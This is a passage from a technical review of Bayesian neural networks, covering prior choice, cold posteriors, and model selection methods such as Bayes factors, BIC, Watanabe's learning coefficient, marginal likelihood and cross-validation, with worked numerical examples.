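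Lampinen and Vehtari conclude that the best models were those with the least informative priors. These priors are still proper and shrink the weights, but they leave open how much to shrink each group, so the conclusion does not support Lee. A flat prior would have left all 291 weights free. With 215 samples, the network could then fit the data exactly, and the posterior would be improper under the usual prior on the noise.

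The improvement took a lot of computing. Sampling the best network took 16 hours, but cross-validating just two hyperparameters at ten values each would have taken about as long. Cross-validating a separate scale for each of the 27 inputs would have been practically impossible.

Empirical Bayes did badly on the same problem. In preliminary tests, MacKay's hyperparameter updates did not converge for networks of a realistic size. Lampinen and Vehtari had expected this, because the Gaussian approximation to the posterior fails when there are few samples. They cite a 1997 comparison by Vivarelli and Williams that fits this explanation. MacKay's method did worse than MCMC on an image classification problem when the training sets were small, but the difference was not significant with the full dataset.

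Their other two case studies provide less evidence about priors. In one, networks reconstructed gas bubbles in a liquid from electrical measurements, and the Bayesian version misclassified 5.9% of the pixels, against 6.7% for the committee. In the other, networks found tree trunks in photographs using 84 image features. The error rates were 13% for the committee, 12% for the Bayesian network and 11% with relevance determination, and none of these differences was significant.

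Other researchers had mixed results with relevance determination. According to Lampinen and Vehtari, Penny and Roberts found in 1999 that it was rarely useful, but they used the evidence method. Husmeier, Penny and Roberts used MCMC in 1998 and found that it improved the results in three cases and made them considerably worse in two. They suspected that the chains had not converged, since relevance determination slows convergence. Lampinen and Vehtari checked their own chains for convergence and never saw relevance determination make predictions worse.

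### Cold posteriors

Modern image classifiers have far more weights than any of these networks, so the choice of prior should matter more. The main evidence comes from the debate about cold posteriors, which have the density

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ is 1 for the ordinary posterior and less than 1 for a cold one. In the earlier example of a Gaussian mean, the posterior with $\alpha = 1$ has mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. With $T = 0.1$ the mean stays at 1.6 and the variance falls to 0.02. As $T$ approaches zero, the distribution collapses onto its mode, which is the solution that ordinary training with weight decay looks for.

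In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues reported that careful sampling from the ordinary posterior (temperature $T = 1$) gave systematically worse predictions than a single network trained by stochastic gradient descent. Cooling the posterior to $T < 1$ improved predictions significantly, including those of a ResNet-20 (a 20-layer image network) on CIFAR-10. If the prior and likelihood are right and the sampling is accurate, no other temperature should do better on average than $T = 1$. The result therefore suggested that one of the three was at fault, and Wenzel and colleagues mainly suspected the standard Gaussian prior.

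In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) attributed the effect instead to the usual priors overestimating the randomness of the labels. Labels in popular image datasets are very reliable, so a second label for the same picture would add little information, but the model behaves as if it could add more. For Gaussian process regression, they showed that any positive temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior under a different prior.

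Raising a Gaussian density to the power $1/T$ multiplies its variance by $T$. If the noise variance is $\sigma^2$ and the prior covariance of the function is $C$, the cold posterior is therefore the ordinary posterior for noise variance $T\sigma^2$ and prior covariance $TC$. Choosing $T$ to suit the data is then a way of estimating these scales, which is why Adlam and colleagues compare it to empirical Bayes. Classification has no exact equivalence of this kind.

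The sampler was another possible cause. Wenzel and colleagues had estimated gradients from small batches of data, which adds error. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov and colleagues removed this error by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the full training set, using hundreds of specialised processors. According to Cheng and colleagues, Izmailov's team found that the cold posterior effect in its experiments came largely from data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the training images. These copies are not independent observations, so the usual likelihood no longer describes the data correctly.

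This does not completely explain the effect. Cheng and colleagues also cite 2022 work by Nabarro and colleagues in which the effect persisted even when the model handled augmentation in a principled Bayesian way. But the partial explanation weakens the case against the Gaussian prior, since a fault in the likelihood can produce the same effect.

### Priors modelled on trained weights

Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021) tested whether a better prior would remove the effect in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*. They first examined the weights of networks trained without a prior. In fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, the weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, neighbouring weights in a filter were correlated.

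They then turned these observations into priors. For the heavy tails they used Laplace and Student-t distributions. For the correlations they used a Gaussian in which two weights in the same filter have covariance

$$\sigma^2 e^{-d/\lambda},$$

where $d$ is the distance between their pixels. With $\sigma = \lambda = 1$, adjacent weights have a correlation of 0.37. Fortuin and colleagues compare this procedure to empirical Bayes, because the data influence the prior, but they took only the general shape from the trained weights and did not fit the constants.

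The results depended on the type of network.

- In fully connected networks with 100 units per layer, the heavy-tailed priors had lower error than the Gaussian at $T = 1$, on both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Cooling no longer helped, and sometimes it made predictions worse.
- In small convolutional networks, the priors performed about equally at $T = 1$. At lower temperatures the Gaussian priors improved and the heavy-tailed ones got worse.
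- In a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the correlated prior was the best, mainly at low temperatures, so it made the cold posterior effect slightly stronger. Without data augmentation, the effect almost disappeared.

In the fully connected networks, the Gaussian prior seems to have caused underfitting because it gives very little probability to large weights, and good solutions contained some. Fortuin and colleagues suspect that the ResNet instead tends to overfit at low temperatures, and that the correlated prior limits this overfitting. A heavy-tailed prior can therefore help one network and harm another, and they do not expect any single prior to be best for all networks.

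They repeated the experiments with prior variances four times larger and four times smaller, and the ranking of the priors stayed much the same. On nine small regression datasets, no prior was consistently best and cooling did not help. However, the regression chains had not converged (a standard diagnostic that should be close to 1 was between 1.5 and 2.5), so these results are much less reliable than the classification results.

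Sampling for the main experiments took around 10,000 GPU hours, more than most users have available. Fortuin and colleagues also tried variational inference on the ResNet, approximating the posterior with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Predictions were much worse, and the choice of prior hardly affected them. Fortuin and colleagues suggest that the approximation was too crude to show the differences between the priors.

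### Prior family and inference method

Cheng and colleagues examined this last result on a larger scale. They combined four families of prior (Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t) with seven ways of approximating the posterior, and varied the temperature from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. They left out data augmentation to avoid confounding the results.

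The seven methods belong to three groups:

- Two variational methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, fit an independent Gaussian to each weight.
- One method is the linearised Laplace approximation, here with only the diagonal of the curvature matrix. Cheng and colleagues used it only with priors that their software supported.
- Four particle methods train several networks together and push them apart so that they do not all find the same solution. Two of the methods push the weights apart and the other two push the predictions apart.

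For every combination of method, prior, dataset and temperature, they searched over learning rates and batch sizes, chose the setting with the best validation accuracy, and ran it three times. They measured accuracy and three scores that also depend on the predicted probabilities.

For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for the four priors largely overlapped at all temperatures. Even the Cauchy prior, which has far heavier tails than a Gaussian, had no consistent advantage or disadvantage. The priors differed somewhat on the other scores, most clearly for one particle method on the clothing pictures, but much less than the methods differed from each other.

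The variational methods were the least accurate, even at their best temperature, and cooling clearly helped them. The Laplace approximation did well on the probability it assigned to the correct class, but its confidence matched its accuracy poorly. The particle methods often matched or beat ordinary training, and temperature affected them less, especially the two that push the weights apart.

These results agree with Fortuin and colleagues' variational experiment but not with their sampling experiments, in which the family of prior mattered. The most likely reason is that the variational approximation, an independent Gaussian for each weight, cannot represent heavy tails or correlations in the posterior, whatever the prior. This explanation is untested, because the two groups used different networks and Cheng and colleagues did not run a sampler for comparison.

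Cheng and colleagues caution that their results do not show that priors are unimportant. Because they fixed the hyperparameters, the four priors could all perform poorly, and so appear interchangeable, if their scales were equally unsuitable. In Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, tuning the constants of a Gaussian prior raised accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.8 percentage points without changing the prior's family.

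Varying the temperature does not make up for this. The power $1/T$ applies to both the likelihood and the prior, so the posterior has the same mode at every temperature. At $T = 10^{-7}$ a Gaussian posterior is about 3,000 times narrower than at $T = 1$, but its centre is still the same compromise between fitting the data and shrinking the weights. Only changing $\alpha$ or the noise level would alter that compromise. The experiment therefore tested the effects of the prior's shape and the posterior's width, but not the effect of the amount of shrinkage.

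### Varying the scale

In *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, Koermer and Klein (2025) did vary the scale, though only in small networks with one hidden layer. They generated noisy data from two simple functions, a cubic with one input and a quadratic with two. For each function, they trained 750 variational networks with different combinations of seven hyperparameters, spacing the combinations evenly over the hyperparameters' ranges. They then repeated the experiment with a different measure of distance between the approximation and the true posterior.

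The influence of each hyperparameter was measured with a statistical model that predicts a network's test error from its hyperparameters. The first-order index is the share of the variance in this error that one hyperparameter explains by itself, averaging over the others. The total index also includes every interaction involving that hyperparameter. An interaction counts towards the total index of each hyperparameter involved, so the total indices can sum to more than 100%. The table gives the first-order index for five of the seven hyperparameters, with the total index in brackets. The interval score penalises prediction intervals that are too wide or that miss the data.

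| Hyperparameter | Range | Error, one input | Error, two inputs | Interval score, one input | Interval score, two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0005 to 0.5 | 23% (69%) | 13% (81%) | 19% (74%) | 12% (76%) |
| Prior standard deviation | 0.32 to 3.2 | 1% (36%) | 5% (61%) | 3% (47%) | 4% (40%) |
| Prior mean | −2 to 2 | 1% (26%) | 0% (42%) | 1% (25%) | 1% (37%) |
| Hidden units | 2 to 100 | 4% (36%) | 3% (51%) | 4% (35%) | 4% (44%) |
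| Multiplier on the prior term, $\gamma$ | 0.1 to 10 | 9% (39%) | 1% (46%) | 4% (29%) | 1% (18%) |

The learning rate mattered most. The scale of the prior explained at most 5% of the variance by itself, but between 36% and 61% when its interactions were included. A user who varied only the scale could therefore find a large effect or none, depending on the other settings.

Part of the interaction probably comes from the width of the network. Koermer and Klein gave every weight the same prior standard deviation, regardless of the number of hidden units. Without the $1/\sqrt{H}$ scaling, a network with 100 hidden units has a prior range about seven times as wide as one with 2. They suggest reducing the variance as the number of weights grows. Smaller networks had lower errors on average, which they think could be because the larger ones overfit.

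The multiplier $\gamma$ is more informative than a temperature because it changes the balance between the data and the prior. Koermer and Klein use the same kind of evidence bound as Harvey and colleagues but multiply its KL term by $\gamma$, so the correct Bayesian value is 1. On average, the best value for both functions and both scores was 0.1, the smallest they tried, so too much shrinkage did more harm in these networks than too little. Koermer and Klein attribute this to the prior, which they consider almost certainly wrong and therefore better with less influence. The approximation could also be responsible, since Harvey and colleagues had to give the data more weight to correct a similar fault.

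The best standard deviation for the prior also differed between the two functions. It was near 1 for the cubic and near 0.3, the bottom of the range, for the quadratic. If even two smooth functions with at most two inputs need different values, a fixed default is unlikely to suit both a set of 215 concrete samples and an image classifier.

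## Choosing the number of hidden units and inputs

Lee's flat prior did well in small networks, so using it also requires a way to choose the right size. The standard Bayesian method is to compute the posterior probability of each candidate network. These probabilities are much more sensitive to the prior than predictions are, and under a flat prior they have no definite values.

### The arbitrary constant

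To compare a network $M_1$ with a smaller network $M_0$, divide their marginal likelihoods. The ratio is the Bayes factor,

$$B_{10} = \frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_0)},$$

and if the two networks were equally probable beforehand, it equals the posterior odds.

A flat prior on a weight has density $c$, where $c$ can be any positive number. The constant cancels from the posterior because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule. In a Bayes factor comparing two networks, it also cancels for any parameter they share, such as the noise variance. But in a network with $p$ inputs, adding a hidden unit adds $p+2$ weights ($p+1$ incoming and one outgoing), so the Bayes factor contains $c^{\,p+2}$. With 10 inputs, changing $c$ from 1 to the equally valid 0.001 changes the odds by a factor of $10^{36}$. *Objective Bayes testing of Poisson versus inflated Poisson models*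 (2008) calls such a Bayes factor arbitrary and undefined.

This problem still arises in current software, such as the procedure in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, which switches off some penalties early in training and so leaves flat priors in those directions. The evidence formula omits the constants of these priors, so it can be used to compare two settings only if they have the same number of penalised directions.

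### Very wide priors favour the smaller model

Replacing the flat prior by a very wide Gaussian makes the Bayes factor well defined, but the result depends on the width. Suppose 100 measurements with noise variance 1 have a sample mean of 0.3. Model $M_0$ fixes the true mean at zero, and $M_1$ gives it the prior $N(0, s^2)$. The Bayes factor is

$$B_{10} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+ns^2}}\,\exp\Big(\frac{n\bar y^2}{2}\cdot\frac{ns^2}{1+ns^2}\Big).$$

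| Prior standard deviation $s$ | Estimate of the mean under $M_1$ | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.27 ± 0.09 | 18 to 1 for an unknown mean |
| 1 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 8.6 to 1 for an unknown mean |
| 10 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 1.1 to 1 for zero |
| 100 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 11 to 1 for zero |
| 1,000 | 0.30 ± 0.10 | 111 to 1 for zero |

The sample mean is three standard errors from zero, so a classical test would reject zero with a p-value of 0.003. Once $s$ reaches 1, widening the prior barely changes the estimate, but each tenfold increase in $s$ divides the odds for $M_1$ by about ten. The wide prior spreads its probability over means such as 50 and −80, which the data rule out.

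This is one form of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2015) explains that a Bayesian whose prior has infinite variance will select the null model whatever the data. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) distinguishes this limit from an improper prior, for which the Bayes factor is undefined.

For a hidden unit the effect is much stronger, because every added weight can contribute. If the data determine all $p+2$ weights, making their priors ten times wider divides the marginal likelihood by $10^{p+2}$, which is a trillion for 10 inputs. Lee's bounds make the flat prior proper, but they allow each weight a range of 200,000. In the robot-arm network each unit has three incoming and two outgoing weights. If the data determine each of them to within a range of about 1, the unit has to raise the likelihood by a factor of about $3 \times 10^{26}$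 for the larger network to become more probable.

Widening the prior penalises a hidden unit that acts as a step much less than one that fits a smooth curve. The step's exact steepness doesn't affect the fit, so the share of the prior that produces a given step stays the same as the bounds widen, and only the outgoing weights add to the penalty. A very wide prior therefore favours small networks, and among larger networks it favours those with steps over those with smooth curves.

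### Lee's search with BIC

Lee avoids the constant by using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

$$\log p(D \mid M) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w) - \frac{K}{2}\log n,$$

where $\hat w$ here is the maximum likelihood estimate. It comes from the Laplace approximation. With more data, the log likelihood becomes more sharply curved in proportion to $n$, so the term $-\frac12\log|A|$ contributes $-\frac K2 \log n$ plus a constant. BIC drops every term that does not grow with $n$. The prior is one of these terms, so its undefined constant disappears.

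In the example with 100 measurements, BIC gives odds of 9.0 to 1 for an unknown mean, close to the 8.6 to 1 from a prior with standard deviation 1, which is also the standard deviation of a single measurement. BIC therefore behaves here like a proper prior with about as much information as one observation. Such a prior is often a sensible default, but it is not the flat prior that Lee uses for fitting.

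For the robot arm, Lee computed BIC for every network with 2 to 16 hidden units. The posterior probability derived from these values was about 98% for the network with six. With 200 training cases, BIC requires each extra unit, with its five weights, to raise the likelihood by a factor of $200^{5/2}$, or 566,000. Because the data consist of 400 coordinates, a reduction of only about 6% in the squared error is enough to achieve this.

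The 98% does not allow for the terms that BIC omits. If the remaining 2% all belonged to the network with seven units, a prior 2.2 times narrower on each of its five extra weights would make the odds even. MacKay's evidence, which uses estimated prior scales, peaked at 10 to 12 units on the same problem. Both networks predicted well, so the data do not really establish that six is the right number.

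Choosing inputs as well makes the search much larger. The loan data have 23 inputs and thus 8.4 million possible subsets for each number of hidden units. Lee, in *Model Selection and Model Averaging for Neural Networks*, his thesis, developed a random search for this purpose, called Bayesian Random Searching (BARS):

1. Start with some network, train it and compute its BIC.
2. Propose a similar network, for example with one more hidden unit or one fewer input, and compute its BIC too.
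3. Move to the proposed network with probability $\min(1, B)$, where $B$ is the Bayes factor implied by the two BIC values.
4. Record the BIC of every network tried, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, turn the recorded values into posterior probabilities.

BARS uses the chain only to find good networks, so a single visit to each is enough, whereas an earlier method estimates each network's probability from the share of time the chain spends on it. The user can then keep the best network or average the predictions of several. For the diabetes data, BARS kept four inputs, which were number of pregnancies, blood glucose, body mass and a score for family history.

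BIC still has supporters. *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (2022) uses it to choose both inputs and hidden units, and reports that BIC recovers the true structure more often than out-of-sample error does.

### Training the prior on part of the data

Another remedy keeps the improper prior and uses some of the data to make it proper. In the example with 100 measurements, combining the flat prior with the first measurement $y_1$ gives the distribution $N(y_1, 1)$. This can serve as an ordinary prior for the other 99. The constant $c$ cancels, and the Bayes factor becomes

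$$B_{10} = 9.0\; e^{-y_1^2/2}.$$

If $y_1 = 0.3$, the odds for an unknown mean are 8.6 to 1, but if $y_1 = 2.5$, they are 2.5 to 1 against. *A universal robust bound for the intrinsic Bayes factor* (2024) notes that this method makes the result depend on an arbitrary training sample instead of an arbitrary constant. The intrinsic Bayes factor, which Berger and Pericchi proposed in 1996, therefore averages over all possible training samples. If the measurements are spread as the model assumes, the average is about 6.2 to 1.

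O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor of 1995 does not divide the data. As *Default Bayes Factors for Testing the (In)equality of Several Population Variances* (2020) describes, it trains the prior on the whole likelihood raised to a small power $b$. In the example this gives

$$B_{10} = \sqrt{b}\,\exp\Big((1-b)\,\frac{n\bar y^2}{2}\Big),$$

or 8.6 to 1 for $b = 1/100$, which is equivalent to one observation. With $b = 1/10$ the odds would be 18 to 1, so the user still has a choice to make.

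These methods do not always select the right model. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) tested intrinsic Bayes factors on simulated data from two competing models, one of which had an improper prior. The Bayes factors made very few errors when the model with the improper prior was true, but tended to select the wrong model for some parameter values when the other was true.

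No training sample is large enough to make a flat prior on a neural network's hidden-layer weights proper, although one measurement is enough for a flat prior on a mean. Steep hidden units keep infinite posterior mass however many observations there are. Raising the likelihood to a power does not remove this infinite mass, so both methods need bounds or a proper prior on the hidden layer. With a log-flat prior on the noise variance, the training sample must also be too large for the network to fit exactly, which usually means more observations than weights.

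### Sampling over the number of units

Reversible-jump MCMC treats $H$ as one more unknown. Müller and Rios Insua used it for neural networks, and so did Andrieu, de Freitas and Doucet. Besides the usual changes to the weights, the sampler sometimes proposes to add a hidden unit, with weights $\theta$ drawn from some distribution $q(\theta)$, or to delete one. It accepts an added unit with probability $\min(1, r)$, where

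$$r = \frac{p(D \mid w, \theta)}{p(D \mid w)} \times \frac{\pi(\theta)}{q(\theta)} \times \frac{P(H+1)}{P(H)} \times \frac{\text{probability of proposing the deletion}}{\text{probability of proposing the addition}}.$$

The share of time the chain spends at each $H$ estimates the posterior probability of that network size. The predictions automatically average over network sizes, with no need to compute a marginal likelihood.

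The result still depends on the prior, because $r$ contains the prior density $\pi(\theta)$ of the new weights. Under a flat prior that density is $c^{\,p+2}$, so the sampler cannot run until someone chooses $c$. In the example with 100 measurements, a converged chain would spend 8.6 times as long in the unknown-mean model as in the zero-mean model if $s = 1$, but 11 times as long in the zero-mean model if $s = 100$. Reversible jump therefore needs proper priors with sensible scales, such as Müller and Rios Insua's hierarchical prior.

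Liang (2005), in *Bayesian neural networks for nonlinear time series forecasting*, puts the prior on individual connections instead of hidden units. Deleting all of an input's connections removes that input, so one sampler can select both inputs and hidden units. Paige and Butler, in *Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, compute approximate Bayes factors for the number of hidden units without such a sampler. They integrate out the output weights exactly and use Laplace approximations for the rest.

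### Using a large network instead

Neal avoids the choice with a large network, using the prior to control complexity. With the $1/\sqrt{H}$ scaling, extra units hardly change the marginal likelihood, and relevance determination shrinks the weights on useless inputs.

The four-point example shows how differently BIC and the marginal likelihood treat extra units. The scaled networks with 3 and with 300 steps imply the same distribution for the jumps between data points, so they have the same marginal likelihood and the Bayes factor is 1. But the BIC penalty for 297 extra weights gives odds of about $10^{89}$ to 1 against the larger network. With 100 measurements at each of the four points, the odds would rise to about $10^{386}$ to 1.

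For prediction alone, Neal's approach is the simplest of these options, if the computer can handle the larger network. It does not produce a small, readable model or show whether an input matters at all, so someone who wants to know which four measurements predict diabetes still needs a way to select inputs.

### Why redundant units break BIC

BIC's derivation assumes a regular model. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, calls a model regular for the true distribution if exactly one parameter vector minimizes the expected loss and the loss curves upwards there in every direction. He calls all other models singular, including neural networks.

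A network with one more hidden unit than it needs has infinitely many best weight vectors. The extra unit can have an output weight of zero, in which case its incoming weights can take any values. It can also duplicate another unit, and the two can split the original output weight in any proportion. The curvature stays at zero in these directions as data accumulate, so $\frac K2\log n$ is the wrong penalty.

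Watanabe's theory replaces $K/2$ with a number called the learning coefficient, $\lambda$:

$$\log p(D) = \log p(D \mid w_0) - \lambda \log n + (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term},$$

where $w_0$ is a best weight vector and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. To find $\lambda$, draw weights from the prior and ask how often the resulting network comes within a small tolerance $t$ of the truth, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As $t$ shrinks, this probability falls like $t^\lambda(-\log t)^{m-1}$. With $n$ observations the relevant tolerance is about $1/n$, so the formula measures how much of the prior is practically correct.

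In a regular model, each of the $K$ parameters must lie within about $\sqrt t$ of its true value. The probability is then proportional to $t^{K/2}$, so $\lambda = K/2$, as BIC assumes. A singular model has a smaller $\lambda$ if the prior density is positive at the singularities, because many more weight vectors are nearly correct.

The network $f(x) = \beta\tanh(\gamma x)$, with a true function of zero, shows the difference. When both weights are small the output is close to $\beta\gamma x$, so the network is nearly correct whenever the product $\beta\gamma$ is small. If both weights are uniform between −1 and 1, the probability that $|\beta\gamma| < \epsilon$ is

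$$\epsilon\,\Big(1 + \log\frac1\epsilon\Big).$$

The tolerance is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so $\lambda = \frac12$ and $m = 2$, whereas BIC uses $K/2 = 1$. With 1,000 observations, BIC subtracts 6.9 from the log evidence, while Watanabe's formula subtracts 1.5 plus the bounded term.

A redundant unit adds at most $\frac12$ to $\lambda$ in a network with one output, because setting one weight to zero switches it off. BIC instead adds $(p+2)/2$ for a network with $p$ inputs, which is 6 when $p=10$. For the robot arm, which has two outputs, the correct penalty is at most 1 and BIC's is 2.5. These penalties correspond to factors of at most 200 and about 566,000 against a redundant unit. BIC is therefore biased towards small networks when the extra units are truly redundant. No finite network exactly represents the sines and cosines of the robot arm, so the calculation describes an extreme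 case for that problem.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes the opposite bias, in which BIC tends in practice to prefer models with too few constraints. Both biases are possible because BIC penalizes directions that have no effect and ignores the width of the prior in directions that do. The learning coefficient corrects only the first error. The width of the prior is in the bounded term, which need not be small. With Lee's bound of 100,000, each output weight of a redundant unit can contribute about 12 to that term. Watanabe also assumes a bounded parameter space, so his formula does not apply to a flat prior without bounds.

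### The effect of a Jeffreys prior

Watanabe notes that the Jeffreys prior is zero at singularities, and that a singular model with this prior has $\lambda \ge K/2$. In the tanh network, for example, changing $\gamma$ has no effect on the output when $\beta = 0$, so the Fisher information has determinant zero there. Near that line the Jeffreys density is proportional to $|\beta|$. The prior probability that $|\beta| < \epsilon$ is then proportional to $\epsilon^2$ instead of $\epsilon$, which raises $\lambda$ from $\frac12$ to $1 = K/2$.

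This is because the Jeffreys prior measures the volume of a region by how many distinguishable distributions it contains, and all the settings that switch off a redundant unit produce the same distribution. The prior therefore gives that distribution no extra weight for being produced by many settings, and it penalises a redundant unit at least as much as BIC does. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) likewise warns that $\lambda$ could exceed $K/2$ under a prior that is zero at the singularities. BIC therefore suits a Jeffreys prior better than the flat prior Lee uses it with.

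Using $\lambda$ in practice is difficult because it depends on the unknown true function. For a network with six units, $\lambda$ differs depending on whether the true function needs four units or five. The 2013 paper points out that $\lambda$ jumps as the true function changes, so substituting an estimate of that function does not work. Its criterion instead averages over the smaller models that might be true. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) avoids computing $\lambda$. It raises the likelihood to the power $1/\log n$, samples from the resulting posterior, and averages the log likelihood over the samples. At that power, the average falls below its best value by about the required penalty, $\lambda\log n$. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) proposes another criterion, meant to improve on both.

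Exact learning coefficients are known only for particular models. Kurumadani (2024) says in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* that there is no broadly applicable method of calculating them. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) extends the exact results, but it covers models with two parameters, and even a small network has dozens.

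### Evidence and prediction in deep networks

Immer and colleagues ranked deep networks by a Laplace estimate of the evidence and found that the ranking agreed well with test accuracy. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the evidence is the wrong criterion for choosing a trained network, because it measures how probable the training data were under the prior rather than how well the network's posterior will predict new data.

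Their clearest example has no approximation error. They generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sines and cosines with nine frequencies, and compared a model with all nine against one with only the lowest three. Every coefficient had the prior $N(0,1)$. The larger model fitted the true function much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the smaller model, which gives odds of 65 billion to one in favour of the smaller model. The larger model predicted better from about 50 points onwards, but it did not have the higher evidence until there were 297.

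Watanabe gives an identity that explains the delay. If $F_n$ is minus the log evidence for $n$ observations and $G_n$ is the expected loss on the next one, then on average

$$G_n = F_{n+1} - F_n.$$

The evidence sums the losses from the first observation to the last, while future performance depends only on the latest increment. A wide prior makes the first few predictions very poor, and that early loss stays in the total. Once there are enough data that the prior has little influence, the early loss adds the same constant to $F_n$ and $F_{n+1}$, so it cancels from their difference. This is also why the odds in the table changed so much while the estimate of the mean did not.

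Lotfi and colleagues examined 25 convolutional and residual networks on the CIFAR images. With a prior precision of 100, networks with higher Laplace evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. With precisions of 0.1 and 0.001, the correlation was negative, although the accuracies had hardly changed. Estimating the precision from the data made the correlation positive again, and it was stronger when each layer had its own precision. When all layers shared one precision, the correlation was still negative among the convolutional networks.

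The Laplace approximation may cause part of this failure because it captures only one mode of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with data from $N(\sin w, 1)$ and a uniform prior on $w$. Widening the prior includes more equally good values of $w$, so the true evidence stays roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate keeps falling. For a network with 20 logistic units, a Laplace estimate that counts only one of the $2.6 \times 10^{24}$ equivalent weight vectors is too low by about that factor. The exact evidence might therefore rank deep networks better than these experiments suggest. Nobody can check this directly because, as Pal and Rai note, the exact evidence is impossible to compute for a deep network.

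The prior also caused part of the problem in the example with nine frequencies. The true coefficients had standard deviations of $1/d^2$ at frequency $d$, so the prior was 81 times too wide at the ninth. With the right standard deviations, the same model did well at every sample size. MacKay would count the low evidence as a useful warning about that prior. Lotfi and colleagues agree that sensitivity to the prior is not itself a defect, but they object to using the evidence to predict test performance.

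A theoretical argument supports choosing the network size by the evidence. For models with a bounded loss, Germain and colleagues proved in 2016 that an upper limit on the expected test loss falls as the evidence rises. Lotfi and colleagues reply that the limit applies to a typical single network from the posterior, not to the averaged prediction. The limit also requires a prior fixed in advance. Comparing 15 network sizes, as Lee did, would loosen it only slightly, but tuning a continuous prior scale removes the guarantee.

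### The conditional marginal likelihood

Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms. The conditional log marginal likelihood is

$$\sum_{i=m}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),$$

where $m$ is now a cut-off that the user chooses. The observations before the cut-off turn the prior into a posterior, and only the later ones count. This is the idea behind the intrinsic Bayes factor, with a much larger training sample. In the example with nine frequencies and $m = 85$, the larger model scores 28.9 and the smaller one 11.45, so the ranking is now correct. On the CIFAR networks, the correlation with test accuracy was positive at both high and low prior precisions. The exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the match.

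Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that this measure can fail for the same reason as the full evidence. With limited data, a model can do badly because its prior conflicts with the data or because it cannot represent the truth. Only the first problem fades as data accumulate. If the model with the worse prior is closer to the truth, the two models' loss curves cross, and a sum over part of the curve may still favour the wrong model. The cut-off has to come after the crossing, but the user does not know where the crossing is. Kirsch adds that the "low-data" regime can include a lot of data. Lotfi and colleagues concede that tuning many hyperparameters with their measure can overfit, because the tuning still fits the held-out points.

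Most of Lotfi and colleagues' objections to comparing architectures do not apply when the evidence only sets the scales of a fixed network, as in *laplax* and Pal and Rai's work, because no prior constants are missing. The sensitivity to rescaling that Pal and Rai found is a further reason not to use a Laplace estimate to choose the number of hidden units, $H$.

### Cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from all the others and adds up the log probabilities. Unlike the Bayes factor, it is well defined under an improper prior, because each prediction uses a posterior from which $c$ has cancelled. In the example with 100 measurements and a sample variance of 1, it favours an unknown mean by 3.5 units of log probability for $s = 1$, for $s = 100$ and for a flat prior.

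Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the log evidence is equivalent to holding out some of the observations, scoring the predictions for them, and averaging the scores over every held-out size and every possible set of that size. The average includes cases where the model must predict nearly all the data from almost none, and those cases make the evidence sensitive to the prior.

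Cross-validation is less suitable for finding out whether a unit or an input is needed. If the true mean is zero, leave-one-out still selects the model with an unknown mean about 16% of the time, however large the sample. BIC makes this mistake 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.2% with 10,000. The mistake has little effect on predictions, since the estimate of the unnecessary mean will be close to zero, but it may matter to a scientist who wants to know which inputs are relevant. *Rejoinder*, a contribution to a debate about leave-one-out methods in psychology, argues on related grounds for using Bayes' rule to compare models as well as to estimate their parameters.

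Leave-one-out cross-validation would take too long because it refits the network for every observation, so most people divide the data into about ten parts. Watanabe's widely applicable information criterion needs only one sampling run for each model. It penalizes the fit by the sum of the posterior variances of the observations' log probabilities. This estimates the same quantity as leave-one-out, and his theory covers singular models too. With Lee's bounded flat prior and a proper posterior, a user could therefore compare one to ten hidden units with ten sampling runs. Choosing among millions of subsets of inputs would still require a search like BARS, and the more subsets it tries, the more likely the best score is partly luck.
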